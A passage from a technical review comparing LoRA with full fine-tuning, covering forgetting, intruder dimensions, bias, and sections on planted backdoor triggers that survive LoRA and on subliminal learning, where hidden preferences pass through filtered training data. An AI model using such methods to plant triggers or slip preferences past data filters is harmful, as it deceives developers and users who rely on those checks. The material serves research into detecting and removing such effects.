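Steele trained four encoder models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and two decoder models with LoRA only. Each run trained for five epochs on the examples with 100 votes each plus 20,000 ordinary ones. The loss on contested examples rose during LoRA training in all six models, but fell during full fine-tuning. These are the results for RoBERTa on SNLI, one of the two datasets, with three seeds per method.

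| | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on contested examples | rises | rises | falls |
| Change in loss on clean examples | −0.59 | −0.68 | −1.05 |
| Accuracy on held-out examples | 54% to 60% | 61% to 64% | 67% to 69% |

LoRA was less accurate on examples that neither method had trained on, and it also learned the clean examples less well. These results count against explaining the rise in loss on contested examples as resistance to noise, where LoRA could generalise better by not memorising partly arbitrary labels. In a control, Steele trained LoRA on the full distribution of votes instead of the majority label, so that the model no longer had to commit to a disputed answer. The loss on contested examples still rose by 0.176, compared with 0.170 with the majority label.

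A failure to learn is a better explanation, since LoRA on BERT at rank 1 scored 33.3%, no better than guessing among three labels. The learning rate may have caused much of this failure. Steele used 0.00002 for every method to isolate the effect of rank. Alderete and colleagues' best LoRA rate would be about 0.00014, seven times Steele's, after adjusting for Steele's smaller scaling factor with Chen and colleagues' formula. This comparison is only a rough guide because the models differ.

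Steele argues that the low rank is responsible, partly because IA³, which trains only vectors that rescale the model's activations, did not raise the loss on contested examples (it changed by −0.003). But IA³ lowered the loss on clean examples by only 0.154, so that model had hardly learned anything.

Steele also compares the gradients of clean and contested examples, which are the directions in which the examples push the weights. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Under LoRA at rank 4, the similarity stayed at about 0.80, while under full fine-tuning it fell from about 0.95 to about 0.25. These figures come from one model and one seed. Steele concludes that LoRA has too few directions to fit both groups, whereas full fine-tuning can make separate changes for each.

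The high similarity under LoRA makes the rising loss harder to explain, though. If the gradients of clean and contested examples point in much the same direction, a small step that lowers the loss on clean examples should also lower it on contested ones. But the examples with 100 votes made up only about 5.7% of the training data. The other 20,000 mostly determined the steps, and the comparison left out their gradients. Steele rules out an effect of these other examples because full fine-tuning used them too and the loss didn't rise. However, full fine-tuning could have hidden such an effect by memorising the contested labels.

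The calibration figures suggest that RoBERTa did memorise its training examples under full fine-tuning. It gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.96, and its calibration error (the average difference between confidence and accuracy) was 0.018. Its accuracy on those examples must therefore have been between 94% and 98%, far above the 67% to 69% on held-out examples. So memorisation partly explains the falling loss under full fine-tuning, and too little learning probably explains the rising loss under LoRA. Repeating the runs with a tuned learning rate for each method would show whether any of the difference remains.

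Steele notes that some of the clean examples may be ones that a model can solve with shortcuts. If so, a model that learns mainly from clean examples could come to rely on those shortcuts. Steele did not change any cue to see whether the output changed, so the study does not measure reliance.

### How a better starting point can slow LoRA down

The similarity bias depends on LoRA making good use of what the base model already has. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier, 2026) analyses a case in which a better starting point slows LoRA down. The case is a single-index model, where the correct answer depends on one weighted sum of the inputs, defined by a direction w*. The base model has weights μw*, where μ lies between 0 and 1 and measures its alignment with the target. LoRA adds a rank-1 update uw, where u is a number and w is a direction of length 1.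 Training has to turn w towards w* and raise u until the combined weights, μw* + uw, equal w*.

At the start u is close to zero and w is random, so m, the overlap between w and w*, is close to zero too. In the simplest case, where the answer is the weighted sum itself, the early changes are

rate of change of u = (1 − μ)m − u

rate of change of m = (1 − μ)u

Neither quantity can grow without the other, and both start out tiny. The factor 1 − μ is the part of the target that the base model is missing. When the base model is already well aligned with the target, there is little left to correct, so LoRA gets only a weak training signal for correcting it. Nwemadji and colleagues compare this to a particle at the top of a cliff that flattens as μ approaches 1.

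The time LoRA needs to get beyond this early search is proportional to

τ = (1 + √(1 + 4(1 − μ)²)) / (2(1 − μ)²)

| Alignment μ | Mean squared error before LoRA | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 101 |

The search takes about 53 times as long at an alignment of 0.9 as at 0.1. But the model at 0.9 has a much lower error at first, and the model at 0.1 overtakes it only after finding the target direction.

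The delay arises because LoRA's update is a product of two matrices. Full fine-tuning changes the weights directly, so in this linear problem each small step would remove the same fraction of the missing part whatever the value of μ. The main analysis covers only LoRA, but this calculation suggests that in a short training run, LoRA might leave a nearly correct use of a feature unchanged while full fine-tuning finishes correcting it.

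Alignment here means that the base model's output already depends on the feature in roughly the way the task requires. This differs from a similarity bias. A base model can recognise dates without linking them to any label, and its alignment with a date-based rule would then be zero. The theory also contains only one relevant direction, so it cannot predict which of two features a model would learn.

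The effect also depends on the task and the loss function. With ReLU, a common non-linear function in neural networks, the search speeds up slightly as alignment rises to 0.2, then slows down as alignment rises further. If the answer is z³ − 3z, where z is the weighted sum, LoRA gets stuck at an alignment close to 0.325. Training on the squared answers first, then returning to the original ones, lets it make progress again. With a loss that only rewards correlation between the prediction and the answer, alignment has no effect on LoRA's progress in the linear case.

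Nwemadji and colleagues also pretrained small vision transformers and used LoRA to adapt checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. They adapted one set of models from handwritten letters to pictures of clothing, and the other from photographs of objects to house numbers.

| Tasks | Checkpoint | Accuracy on the pretraining task | New task, 20 epochs of LoRA | New task, 100 epochs of LoRA |
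|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to clothing | 2 | 87.5% | 77.9% | 79.0% |
| Letters to clothing | 5 | 91.1% | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| Letters to clothing | 100 | 93.3% | 76.9% | 77.5% |
| Objects to house numbers | 50 | 73.1% | 27.4% | 40.3% |
| Objects to house numbers | 100 | 75.3% | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| Objects to house numbers | 200 | 76.0% | 23.9% | 35.6% |

In both cases the last checkpoint was best at its original task and worst after adaptation, although some extra pretraining helped at first on the letters. The experiments don't measure alignment with the new task, and getting better at letters doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to recognising clothes. The last checkpoint also doesn't seem to have just adapted more slowly, because longer training should then have narrowed its gap to the best one. Between 20 and 100 epochs, that gap stayed at about 2.7 points on clothing and grew from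 3.4 to 4.7 points on house numbers. The later checkpoints may have had less useful features for the new task.

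## What each method keeps from the base model

A base model has learned both useful and harmful behaviors before anyone adapts it. Prompting leaves all of them in the weights, while LoRA and full fine-tuning both overwrite some of what the model learned in pretraining. How much remains affects which features the adapted model relies on, because it may keep using features that the base model used.

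### New directions in the weights

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared what the two methods do to a weight matrix when they reach similar accuracy. They applied singular value decomposition to each whole matrix before and after training, whereas spectral truncation decomposes only the weight change. They then took the ten strongest pieces of the trained matrix and compared the output direction of each one, y, with every output direction x_i of the base matrix. They call y an *intruder dimension* if it resembles none of them:

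max cos(y, x_i) < ε

The maximum runs over all the base directions, and ε is a threshold that the researchers varied, with 0.5 as a typical value.

In three-dimensional space, no direction can be very different from all three axes, since its cosine similarity with the closest one is at least 0.58. When a matrix has 768 output directions, a direction can differ much more from all of them. For example, an even mixture of all 768 has a similarity of only 0.036 with each.

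An intruder appears when training adds a new direction strong enough to rank among the pretrained ones. Adding a random direction to a matrix would also create an intruder if the direction's strength exceeded the matrix's largest singular value.

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They also examined LLaMA models that other groups had adapted to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write code. LoRA left intruders at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in LLaMA2-7B, but LLaMA2-7B had none after LoRA training on mathematics at rank 2048. Full fine-tuning almost never left intruders, and mostly made small adjustments to existing directions. Building the update as a product of two matrices, A and B, also seems to contribute to LoRA's intruders, because freezing A and training only B sharply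 reduced their number.

The contrast is weaker for code. When the researchers counted new directions across the whole matrix, rather than only among its ten strongest pieces, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers. The researchers suggest that code differs so much from ordinary text that both methods have to add many.

### Forgetting at equal accuracy

Forgetting means getting worse at what the base model could do. For RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues measured how well the adapted model still predicted hidden words in a sample of its pretraining text. For LLaMA2-7B, they averaged its scores on three benchmarks unrelated to the new task. LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning on every task.

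Learning less does not fully explain this for RoBERTa. On MNLI, full fine-tuning scored 87.5% and LoRA scored between 86.8% and 87.4%, depending on the rank. The gap was larger on two common-sense tasks, where LoRA at rank 64 scored more than three points below full fine-tuning.

LoRA's advantage depends on its learning rate. Raising the rate for LoRA at rank 8 on MNLI left final accuracy similar but increased both the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Across these runs, the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97. Full fine-tuning used only one rate, 0.00001, so the sweep doesn't show how much its forgetting would have varied with the learning rate.

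To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix after training:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here σuvᵀ is the intruder's piece of the trained matrix. Setting λ to 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes that piece. The table gives the percentage change in test accuracy and in the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused.

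| Model and task | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 8 | −0.2 | −14.5 | −1.9 | −23.1 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |

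Modestly reducing the strength of an intruder dimension usually undid much of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy. But intruder dimensions also contribute to performance on the task, so larger reductions can hurt accuracy. On MNLI at rank 1, cutting the intruder to a tenth of its strength lowered accuracy by 18.7%.

As a control, the researchers scaled down a neighbouring pretrained direction of similar strength. Forgetting increased and accuracy fell faster, so the models were sensitive to losing a strong direction. The researchers did not test shrinking all of ΔW evenly, which at rank 1 is nearly the same as shrinking an intruder because the update has only one component. The experiments therefore show that intruders contribute to forgetting, but not that shrinking an intruder works better than shrinking the whole update.

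They also do not show which input features an intruder responds to. Finding an intruder requires only the weights, and the tests of forgetting did not change any cue. In a classifier of film reviews, an intruder might respond to the opinion, a date or both.

This would be easy to check for a natural cue. Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled the intruders in models trained on MNLI, QQP and FEVER, but recorded only overall accuracy. Sun and Troitskii measured the group gap for word overlap on the same three datasets. If lowering λ shrank that gap faster than scaling down the whole update by a comparable amount, the intruders would account for more than their share of the model's reliance on the cue.

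### How much of its rank LoRA uses

A trained LoRA update may use far fewer directions than its rank allows. Researchers measure this in two ways, both starting from the update's singular values.

*Stable rank* is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest piece:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … ) / σ₁²

*Effective rank* depends on how evenly the singular values are spread, and is the exponential of the entropy of their shares of the total. A rank-8 update with one singular value of 4 and seven of 1 has a stable rank of 23/16, or about 1.4, and an effective rank of about 6.6. Both would be 8 if all eight values were equal. Stable rank is the better guide to whether one direction dominates, while effective rank better shows how many directions contribute, even weakly.

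In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained two sizes of RoBERTa on three tasks. They raised LoRA's rank from 1 to the full width of the matrix and chose the learning rate separately for each configuration. The update's stable rank grew much more slowly than its nominal rank and stayed within a narrow range. Accuracy was high as long as the stable rank of the combined weights, W + ΔW, remained close to the base model's, and fell once it passed a threshold that varied with the task and model. They conclude that LoRA works well because it stays close to the base weights. But this is a correlation, and poor training could cause both the change in stable rank and the lower accuracy.

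Shuttleworth and colleagues found the same shortfall when they measured effective rank. They trained RoBERTa-base on MNLI with LoRA at rank 768, the full width of the model's attention matrices, so the rank no longer limited the updates to those matrices. The effective rank stayed below 50 when the scaling constant α was fixed at 8, and was above 100 when α was twice the rank. With full fine-tuning, it was consistently above 400. At high ranks, fixing α also produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting than scaling it with the rank, although accuracy on the new tasks was about the same.

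If updates of different nominal rank use similar numbers of directions, finding no difference in which features the models rely on provides little evidence for or against the limited-room hypothesis. These comparisons would be more informative if researchers also reported the stable or effective rank of each trained update.

### Toxicity and social bias

The two fairness studies from 2024 disagree about whether LoRA keeps more of a base model's bias, but they trained models to learn very different things.

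*Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* tested whether fine-tuning could remove toxicity from Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B. The researchers collected toxic completions of prompts about gender and sexual orientation, and had another language model write five harmless alternatives to each. They then fine-tuned the original models on the alternatives and used a judge model to label the new completions. Full fine-tuning removed most of the toxicity. LoRA left most of it in place at low ranks, but came closer to full fine-tuning at higher ranks.

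The researchers also compared each adapted Llama-2 model's next-token probabilities with the base model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence rose with LoRA's rank and was much larger still after full fine-tuning, so the models that kept more of the toxicity had also changed less overall.

LoRA may have had too little training. The toxicity experiments used a shared learning rate of 0.00005, which tends to put LoRA at a disadvantage. They also made only one pass through the data, with 256 examples per update.

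The majority and minority groups whose accuracy gap widened at lower ranks were the two classes in a sentiment task, not social groups. The researchers had made one class rarer in training. The table shows the gap between the two classes' accuracies, in percentage points, on SST2, a set of short sentences, at one of the two levels of imbalance that the study reports. The contrast between the models is similar at the other level.

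| Model | LoRA, rank 2 | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| OPT 1.3B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

LoRA had the larger gap on GPT-2, but the methods were almost equal on the bigger OPT model. The study's OPT figures for IMDB are inconclusive because they are identical at both levels of imbalance, which looks like a copying error.

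*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* examined bias as a side effect of LoRA and full fine-tuning, using training tasks deliberately chosen not to teach fairness. The researchers adapted two image models to classify faces by age or gender, and Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to detect hate speech, translate sentences and model restaurant reviews. The classification experiments used five seeds. The two methods performed equally well overall.

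Neither method was consistently fairer, and changing the rank had little effect on fairness once it was high enough for the task.

The translation experiment came closest to testing reliance on a spurious cue. Turkish has no separate words for "he" and "she", so a translation into English has to supply a gender. The researchers trained the models either on a balanced set of translations or on one that followed gender stereotypes about occupations. With balanced data, both LoRA and full fine-tuning produced balanced translations. With stereotyped data, the models learned to use occupation as a cue for gender. Mistral relied on this cue about equally under both methods, while Llama-2 relied on it less under LoRA.

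The same study shows that a model's apparent gender bias can depend on how the question is worded. The researchers asked Llama-2 yes-or-no questions about the gender of people who had written 50,000 gender-neutral reviews. The fully fine-tuned model answered "Yes" more than 99% of the time, and the LoRA model answered "No" 99% of the time. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the two answers, the preferences stayed the same. Each model was favouring a word regardless of the question, so a test with only one wording might have suggested a huge difference in gender bias.

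The two studies disagree largely because their training had different aims. If the training examples contradict a habit, losing it is part of the task, and a model that has learned less of the task will keep more of the habit. Matching the methods' performance should remove most of that difference. If the examples are unrelated to the habit, losing it is a side effect, and two equally accurate models can keep different amounts of it. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured this second kind of forgetting. The second fairness study found no similar pattern for social bias, so the side effects don't always favour the same method.

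A newer study looks for changes in bias inside the model. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, describe each sentence by how similar its internal representation is to those of 1,000 fixed sentences. This gives the base and adapted models a common set of coordinates. They then measure whether sentences about a social group lie closer to positive statements, such as "This person is trustworthy", or to negative ones:

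B = average distance to negative statements − average distance to positive statements

The bias shift, ΔB, is the adapted model's B minus the base model's. Suppose a group lies 2.2 from the negative statements and 2.0 from the positive ones in the base model, so B is 0.2. If fine-tuning changes these distances to 2.1 and 2.3, B becomes −0.2. ΔB is then −0.4, so the group moved towards the negative statements.

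The researchers fine-tuned three models on harmless and harmful answers with both methods, then blended the weights to get a range of intermediate models. They checked whether ΔB fell as the bias in the models' answers rose, so a correlation closer to −1 means stronger agreement.

| Benchmark | Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Mistral | −0.67 | −0.61 |
| WildGuardMix | Llama | −0.68 | −0.65 |
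| WildGuardMix | Gemma | −0.37 | −0.04 |
| DecodingTrust | Mistral | −0.82 | −0.77 |
| DecodingTrust | Llama | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| DecodingTrust | Gemma | −0.34 | −0.14 |
| ToxiGen | Mistral | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| ToxiGen | Llama | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| ToxiGen | Gemma | −0.31 | −0.25 |

The agreement was weaker under LoRA in eight of the nine comparisons, and for Gemma on the first two benchmarks it was no longer statistically significant. An audit of internal representations may therefore miss more of what LoRA changes in the output. The experiment tests the detector, not which method keeps more bias. Its harmful training examples also add bias instead of removing it, which is the opposite direction from the toxicity study. Jeliński and colleagues note that part of ΔB may reflect a change in how often a model refuses to answer.

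### Planted triggers

A base model may also contain a planted trigger, a word or phrase that makes it give a chosen answer. A user's clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does not penalise the model for responding to it. Training may still disable the trigger, but only as a side effect.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, from January 2026, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on three language models, three classification tasks and two kinds of planted trigger. The trigger still produced the chosen label in 84% to 100% of cases after LoRA training, and in 9% to 100% after full fine-tuning. These figures come from an earlier study with the same set-up. Full fine-tuning removed triggers much better on some tasks, but on one that involved judging whether sentences were grammatical, triggers still worked at least 98% of the time after either method.

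The researchers explain this by the strength and direction of the LoRA update. Suppose that on an input with the trigger, the base weights favour the planted label by 10 points and the update favours the correct one by 2, so the planted label still leads by 8 points. The update would have to be more than five times as strong to reverse the result. Strengthening it would help only if it supported the correct label more than it responded to the trigger. The researchers found that the largest singular value of LoRA's updates was far below that of the base weights.

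Their experiments support the point about strength. When they multiplied a finished LoRA update by a large enough factor, the trigger stopped working, although extreme factors also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. In other experiments, they randomly switched off part of the base weights' contribution during training, which forces the update to learn more of the task. In four tests on sentiment, this reduced the trigger's success rate from at least 87% to between 10% and 66%, without raising the rank. Low rank alone therefore can't explain why ordinary LoRA preserves triggers.

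The researchers also argue, less convincingly, that LoRA learns only a weak update because the base model can already do most of the task. That fits BERT, which scored 76% to 86% on the sentiment tasks before adaptation. But on one of those tasks, LLaMA scored only about 50% before LoRA training, no better than guessing, and about 96% after it. The update must have contributed a great deal, yet the trigger still worked every time.

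LoRA's updates are weak by this account but strong enough to create intruder dimensions, though the two studies measure strength differently. An intruder needs to rank among the ten strongest directions of the trained matrix, while the trigger study compares the update with the strongest direction in the base weights, which can be much stronger than the tenth. The studies also used different models and learning rates. Looking for intruders in a model with a planted trigger would show whether LoRA can add a strong new direction and still leave the old response intact, but nobody has yet done this.

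### Safety training in image generators

Fine-tuning by a user can also weaken a behavior that the developer wanted to keep. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. They took versions that had been trained with 11 safety methods to avoid producing violent or explicit images, fine-tuned them on harmless captioned photographs, and then gave them harmful prompts.

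The robustness score is higher when harmful output increases less. LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning for six of the safety methods, lower for four and the same for one. With the STEREO method, the score was 0.923 after LoRA and 0.383 after full fine-tuning, but with UCE it was 0.819 after LoRA and 0.942 after full fine-tuning.

The size of these differences is hard to interpret because the published scores don't fit the published formula,

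R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δh))

where Δh is the change in the harmfulness score. By this formula, a model that did not change would score 0.5. SalUn, another of the safety methods, gets 1.000 after LoRA, but its harmfulness was only 0.2 on a scale of 100 beforehand. Even if that fell to zero, the formula would give at most 0.55. The scores may still rank the methods correctly, so the count of six against four is safer than the averages.

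The training was also unequal. The LoRA runs lasted one to three epochs and the full fine-tuning runs lasted 10 to 20, all at a learning rate of 0.0001. Both the extra epochs and the shared learning rate would tend to make the fully fine-tuned models change more. The result is consistent with LoRA preserving safety training, but full fine-tuning might have preserved it too if run for as few epochs and at a lower learning rate.

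A third type of run suggests that the number of trained weights is not the deciding factor. Alam and colleagues trained only the cross-attention layers, which link the words of the prompt to what appears in the image, for three to eight epochs. This changes far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, but the robustness score was lower for seven of the 11 safety methods. Because these layers make that link, even a limited change to them may restore an association that safety training had suppressed.

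### How far the model moves

LoRA often, but not always, changes the model less overall than full fine-tuning does. A smaller change would explain much of this evidence, because it would tend to preserve general knowledge and safety training, but also toxicity and planted triggers.

Experiments that changed training settings without switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning support this explanation. Raising LoRA's learning rate made RoBERTa forget more, even though its accuracy on the new task stayed about the same. Raising LoRA's rank in Llama-2 made the model diverge more from the base model and removed more of the toxicity. Alam and colleagues found that safety training generally survived less well as they raised the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0001, although UCE was stable.

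The effects of successive LoRA updates can also accumulate. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, adding each finished LoRA update to the weights before starting the next. At every rank, LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each new task added its own intruder dimensions to the weights. A user who repeatedly merges LoRA updates into a model therefore can't count on LoRA to preserve what the model knew. Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids the problem.

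The direction of the change matters as well as its size. The cross-attention runs damaged safety more than expected for so few trained weights. Shrinking an intruder dimension reduced forgetting, while shrinking a pretrained direction of similar strength increased it.

This explanation agrees with the retained-features hypothesis about new spurious cues, but predicts the opposite result for cues the base model already uses. If the base model already treats the name of a social group as a sign of toxicity, an update that changes the model less should preserve more of that reliance. The proposed similarity bias could arise in the same way. But LoRA readily learns planted dates, so distance from the base model can't be a complete measure of reliance.

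Researchers could test whether LoRA and full fine-tuning differ only because they move a model different distances from the base model. They could train one model with each method to the same task accuracy and the same KL divergence from the base model on unrelated text. They could then compare how the two models respond to changes in a cue the base model already used and in a cue that appeared only in the new training data. If both models relied on each cue to the same degree, distance would explain the usual difference between the methods. Any remaining difference would have to come from the kind of change each method makes.

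## Hidden preferences passed on through training data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a pattern that, unlike a planted date, nobody can see by reading the training data. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. For example, a request might list 192, 437 and 362 and ask for up to ten more values. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a second copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining requests and replies, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

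Training on numbers does not by itself make a model prefer cats. In a control experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the base model Qwen2.5-7B chose cats in 3.1% of its answers. A student whose teacher had no preference chose cats in 2.9%, and a student whose teacher preferred cats chose them in 91.1%.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations along this direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student with the same starting weights can learn to imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also changes its answers about animals. When the researchers added the student's learned shift to the untrained model, it also expressed the preference more often.

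This bears on reliance because a preference for cats is irrelevant to continuing a list. The regularity is in the replies rather than the input, so it isn't quite a spurious cue as defined earlier. But the student can also tie the preference to an irrelevant feature of the input, such as the model's name in its instructions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that begins by telling the model it is Qwen. When tested with the same prompt, a student trained with LoRA at rank 8 named cats in 39.0% of its answers. This fell to 2.6% with an empty system prompt and 1.0% with one that called the model ChatGPT. Applying the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect, while applying it everywhere else preserved very little.

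### Transfer falls as the rank rises

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. Every student started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained on the same data for two epochs. The researchers swept the learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while the rank-1 LoRA student did so 87% of the time. Transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256, and it also declined with rank for owls, dogs and dolphins.

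Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, after excluding rates that made its writing incoherent. This choice can't explain the low result for full fine-tuning, which transferred little at any rate they tried. But an engineer would normally choose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out examples of the task. In a check with one seed, they chose rates this way, and transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins. For owls and dogs, the chosen rates were too low to transfer the preference much at any rank, so an engineer training on those two datasets might see little difference between the methods.

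Nief and colleagues had instead reported an inverted U, with weak transfer at very low and very high ranks. With 10,000 examples, transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats (39.0%), rank 32 for wolves (50.4%) and rank 128 for eagles (71.9%). They also found no transfer under full fine-tuning and concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA.

But they used a learning rate of 0.0002 at every rank, with the scaling factor fixed at 1. By Chen and colleagues' formula, rank 1 needs a learning rate 16 times as high as rank 256 does. Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U for cats with the shared rate, and it disappeared when they tuned the rate for each rank. Their correction is convincing for cats, but they did not test eagles or wolves across ranks. Nief and colleagues' result for eagles shows that a high-rank adapter can acquire some preferences strongly even from 10,000 examples.

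The decline with rank may also depend on the amount of data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students based on Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, on 100,000 number sequences. The log-probability of the preferred answer rose by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256. These gains correspond to multiplying the answer's probability by about 48 and 31, so the effect was only modestly smaller at the higher rank.

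### Ordinary answers and selected preferences

Feng and colleagues found a similar difference between the methods in two other settings. In one of them, phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference for something such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism answers ordinary instructions. Filters remove answers that mention the subject, and a language model checks the rest for subtler signs of the preference. The student model was Gemma-3-4B.

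Every LoRA rank transferred every preference more strongly than full fine-tuning did. In one set of runs, the student named Catholicism in 54% of its answers at rank 8, 26% at rank 256 and 14% after full fine-tuning. Choosing the learning rate by held-out loss gave mostly the same results.

The preference for Catholicism was partly visible in the data, however, since about one example in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When the researchers regenerated the data and filtered them with a stronger model, the rank-1 student named Catholicism about half as often. Some of the transfer therefore probably came from wording a careful reader could notice.

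Logit-linear selection uses text that already exists. Each example has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. A model scores the pair with and without a system prompt s, such as an instruction to love owls:

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a response. Suppose the preferred response and the other response have log-probabilities of −20 and −22 without the owl prompt, and −19 and −23 with it. The gap between them grows from 2 to 4, so w is 2. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores (adjusted for length) and trains the student to favour the preferred responses. The data consist of choices that a love of owls would make slightly more likely, even if none of the responses mentions owls.

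Feng and colleagues tested this with OLMo-2-1B and measured how often the student put owls in its stories. Wherever the preference transferred, it did so more strongly with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning. The trend across LoRA ranks was weaker than with number sequences, and roughly flat for some datasets. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that selected preference data can also affect students built on a different model from the teacher. Number sequences have only a weak effect on such students. After training on a million sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student.

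### Penalties on the weight change

A low rank is one form of regularization, a restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Feng and colleagues suspected that regularization in general, not LoRA in particular, strengthens transfer. To test this, they added penalties to high-rank adapters, which had barely acquired the preference for cats from 10,000 examples.

The L2 penalty shrinks every entry of A and B by the same proportion after each training step. The L1 penalty moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, so small entries become exactly zero. The table shows how often the student named the cat, first with its whole update and then with only the strongest direction of each matrix.

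| Rank and penalty | Whole update | Strongest direction only | Share of the update's energy in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, none | 62% | 55% | 44% |
| 128, none | 0% | 1% | 15% |
| 128, L1 | 80% | 71% | 37% |
| 128, L2 | 78% | 72% | 87% |
| 256, L1 | 71% | 38% | 24% |
| 256, L2 | 79% | 82% | 83% |

These figures come from one seed, and the researchers chose the penalty strengths that gave the most transfer. Still, the change from 0% to about 80% at rank 128 is too large to dismiss. It shows that a high-rank adapter can acquire the preference from the same data if a penalty restrains its training.

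The penalties had a much smaller effect on full fine-tuning. In phantom transfer, an L2 penalty on the distance from the base weights raised the share of answers naming Catholicism from 14% to 21%, and an L1 penalty raised it to 19%. These small increases suggest that not just any kind of regularization is enough.

Part of the reason may be that a penalty on A and B favours low rank, while the same penalty on ΔW does not. The penalty on a direction of strength σ is smallest when its column of B and its row of A each have length √σ, and their squared lengths then add up to 2σ. One direction of strength 2 therefore has a penalty of 4, while four directions of strength 1 have a total penalty of 8. An L2 penalty on ΔW is the same for both updates, because both have an energy (the sum of squared strengths) of 4. This fits the experiments, where the L2 penalty concentrated the adapters' updates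 in about one direction but left the fully fine-tuned update spread over roughly 1,000. Concentrating the update may therefore help the student acquire the preference more than shrinking it does.

In logit-linear selection, the training algorithm has a setting, β, that controls how closely the student stays to the original model. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened transfer at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning. It also made the student better at predicting the preferred response in unseen pairs. At 0.64 these predictions improved further, but some or all of the gain in transfer disappeared. Keeping the student moderately close to the original model seems to help it learn the general pattern in the data, while keeping it too close seems to stop it from adopting the preference.

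### More examples from the same teacher

Adding more unique data had a similar effect to the penalties. With 10,000 examples, only low-rank LoRA acquired the preference for cats well. With 500,000, full fine-tuning and LoRA at every rank tested acquired it strongly. Full fine-tuning needed a million examples to acquire the preference for dogs. Subliminal learning therefore also happens without LoRA, although LoRA needs far less data to produce it.

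Repeating a small dataset was a poor substitute for training on more examples. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 examples for 40 passes, or about 6,000 steps. The students memorised the sequences within a few passes and soon stopped improving on new ones. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but high-rank students still ended below the level that high-rank students reached in about 800 steps with 25,800 examples.

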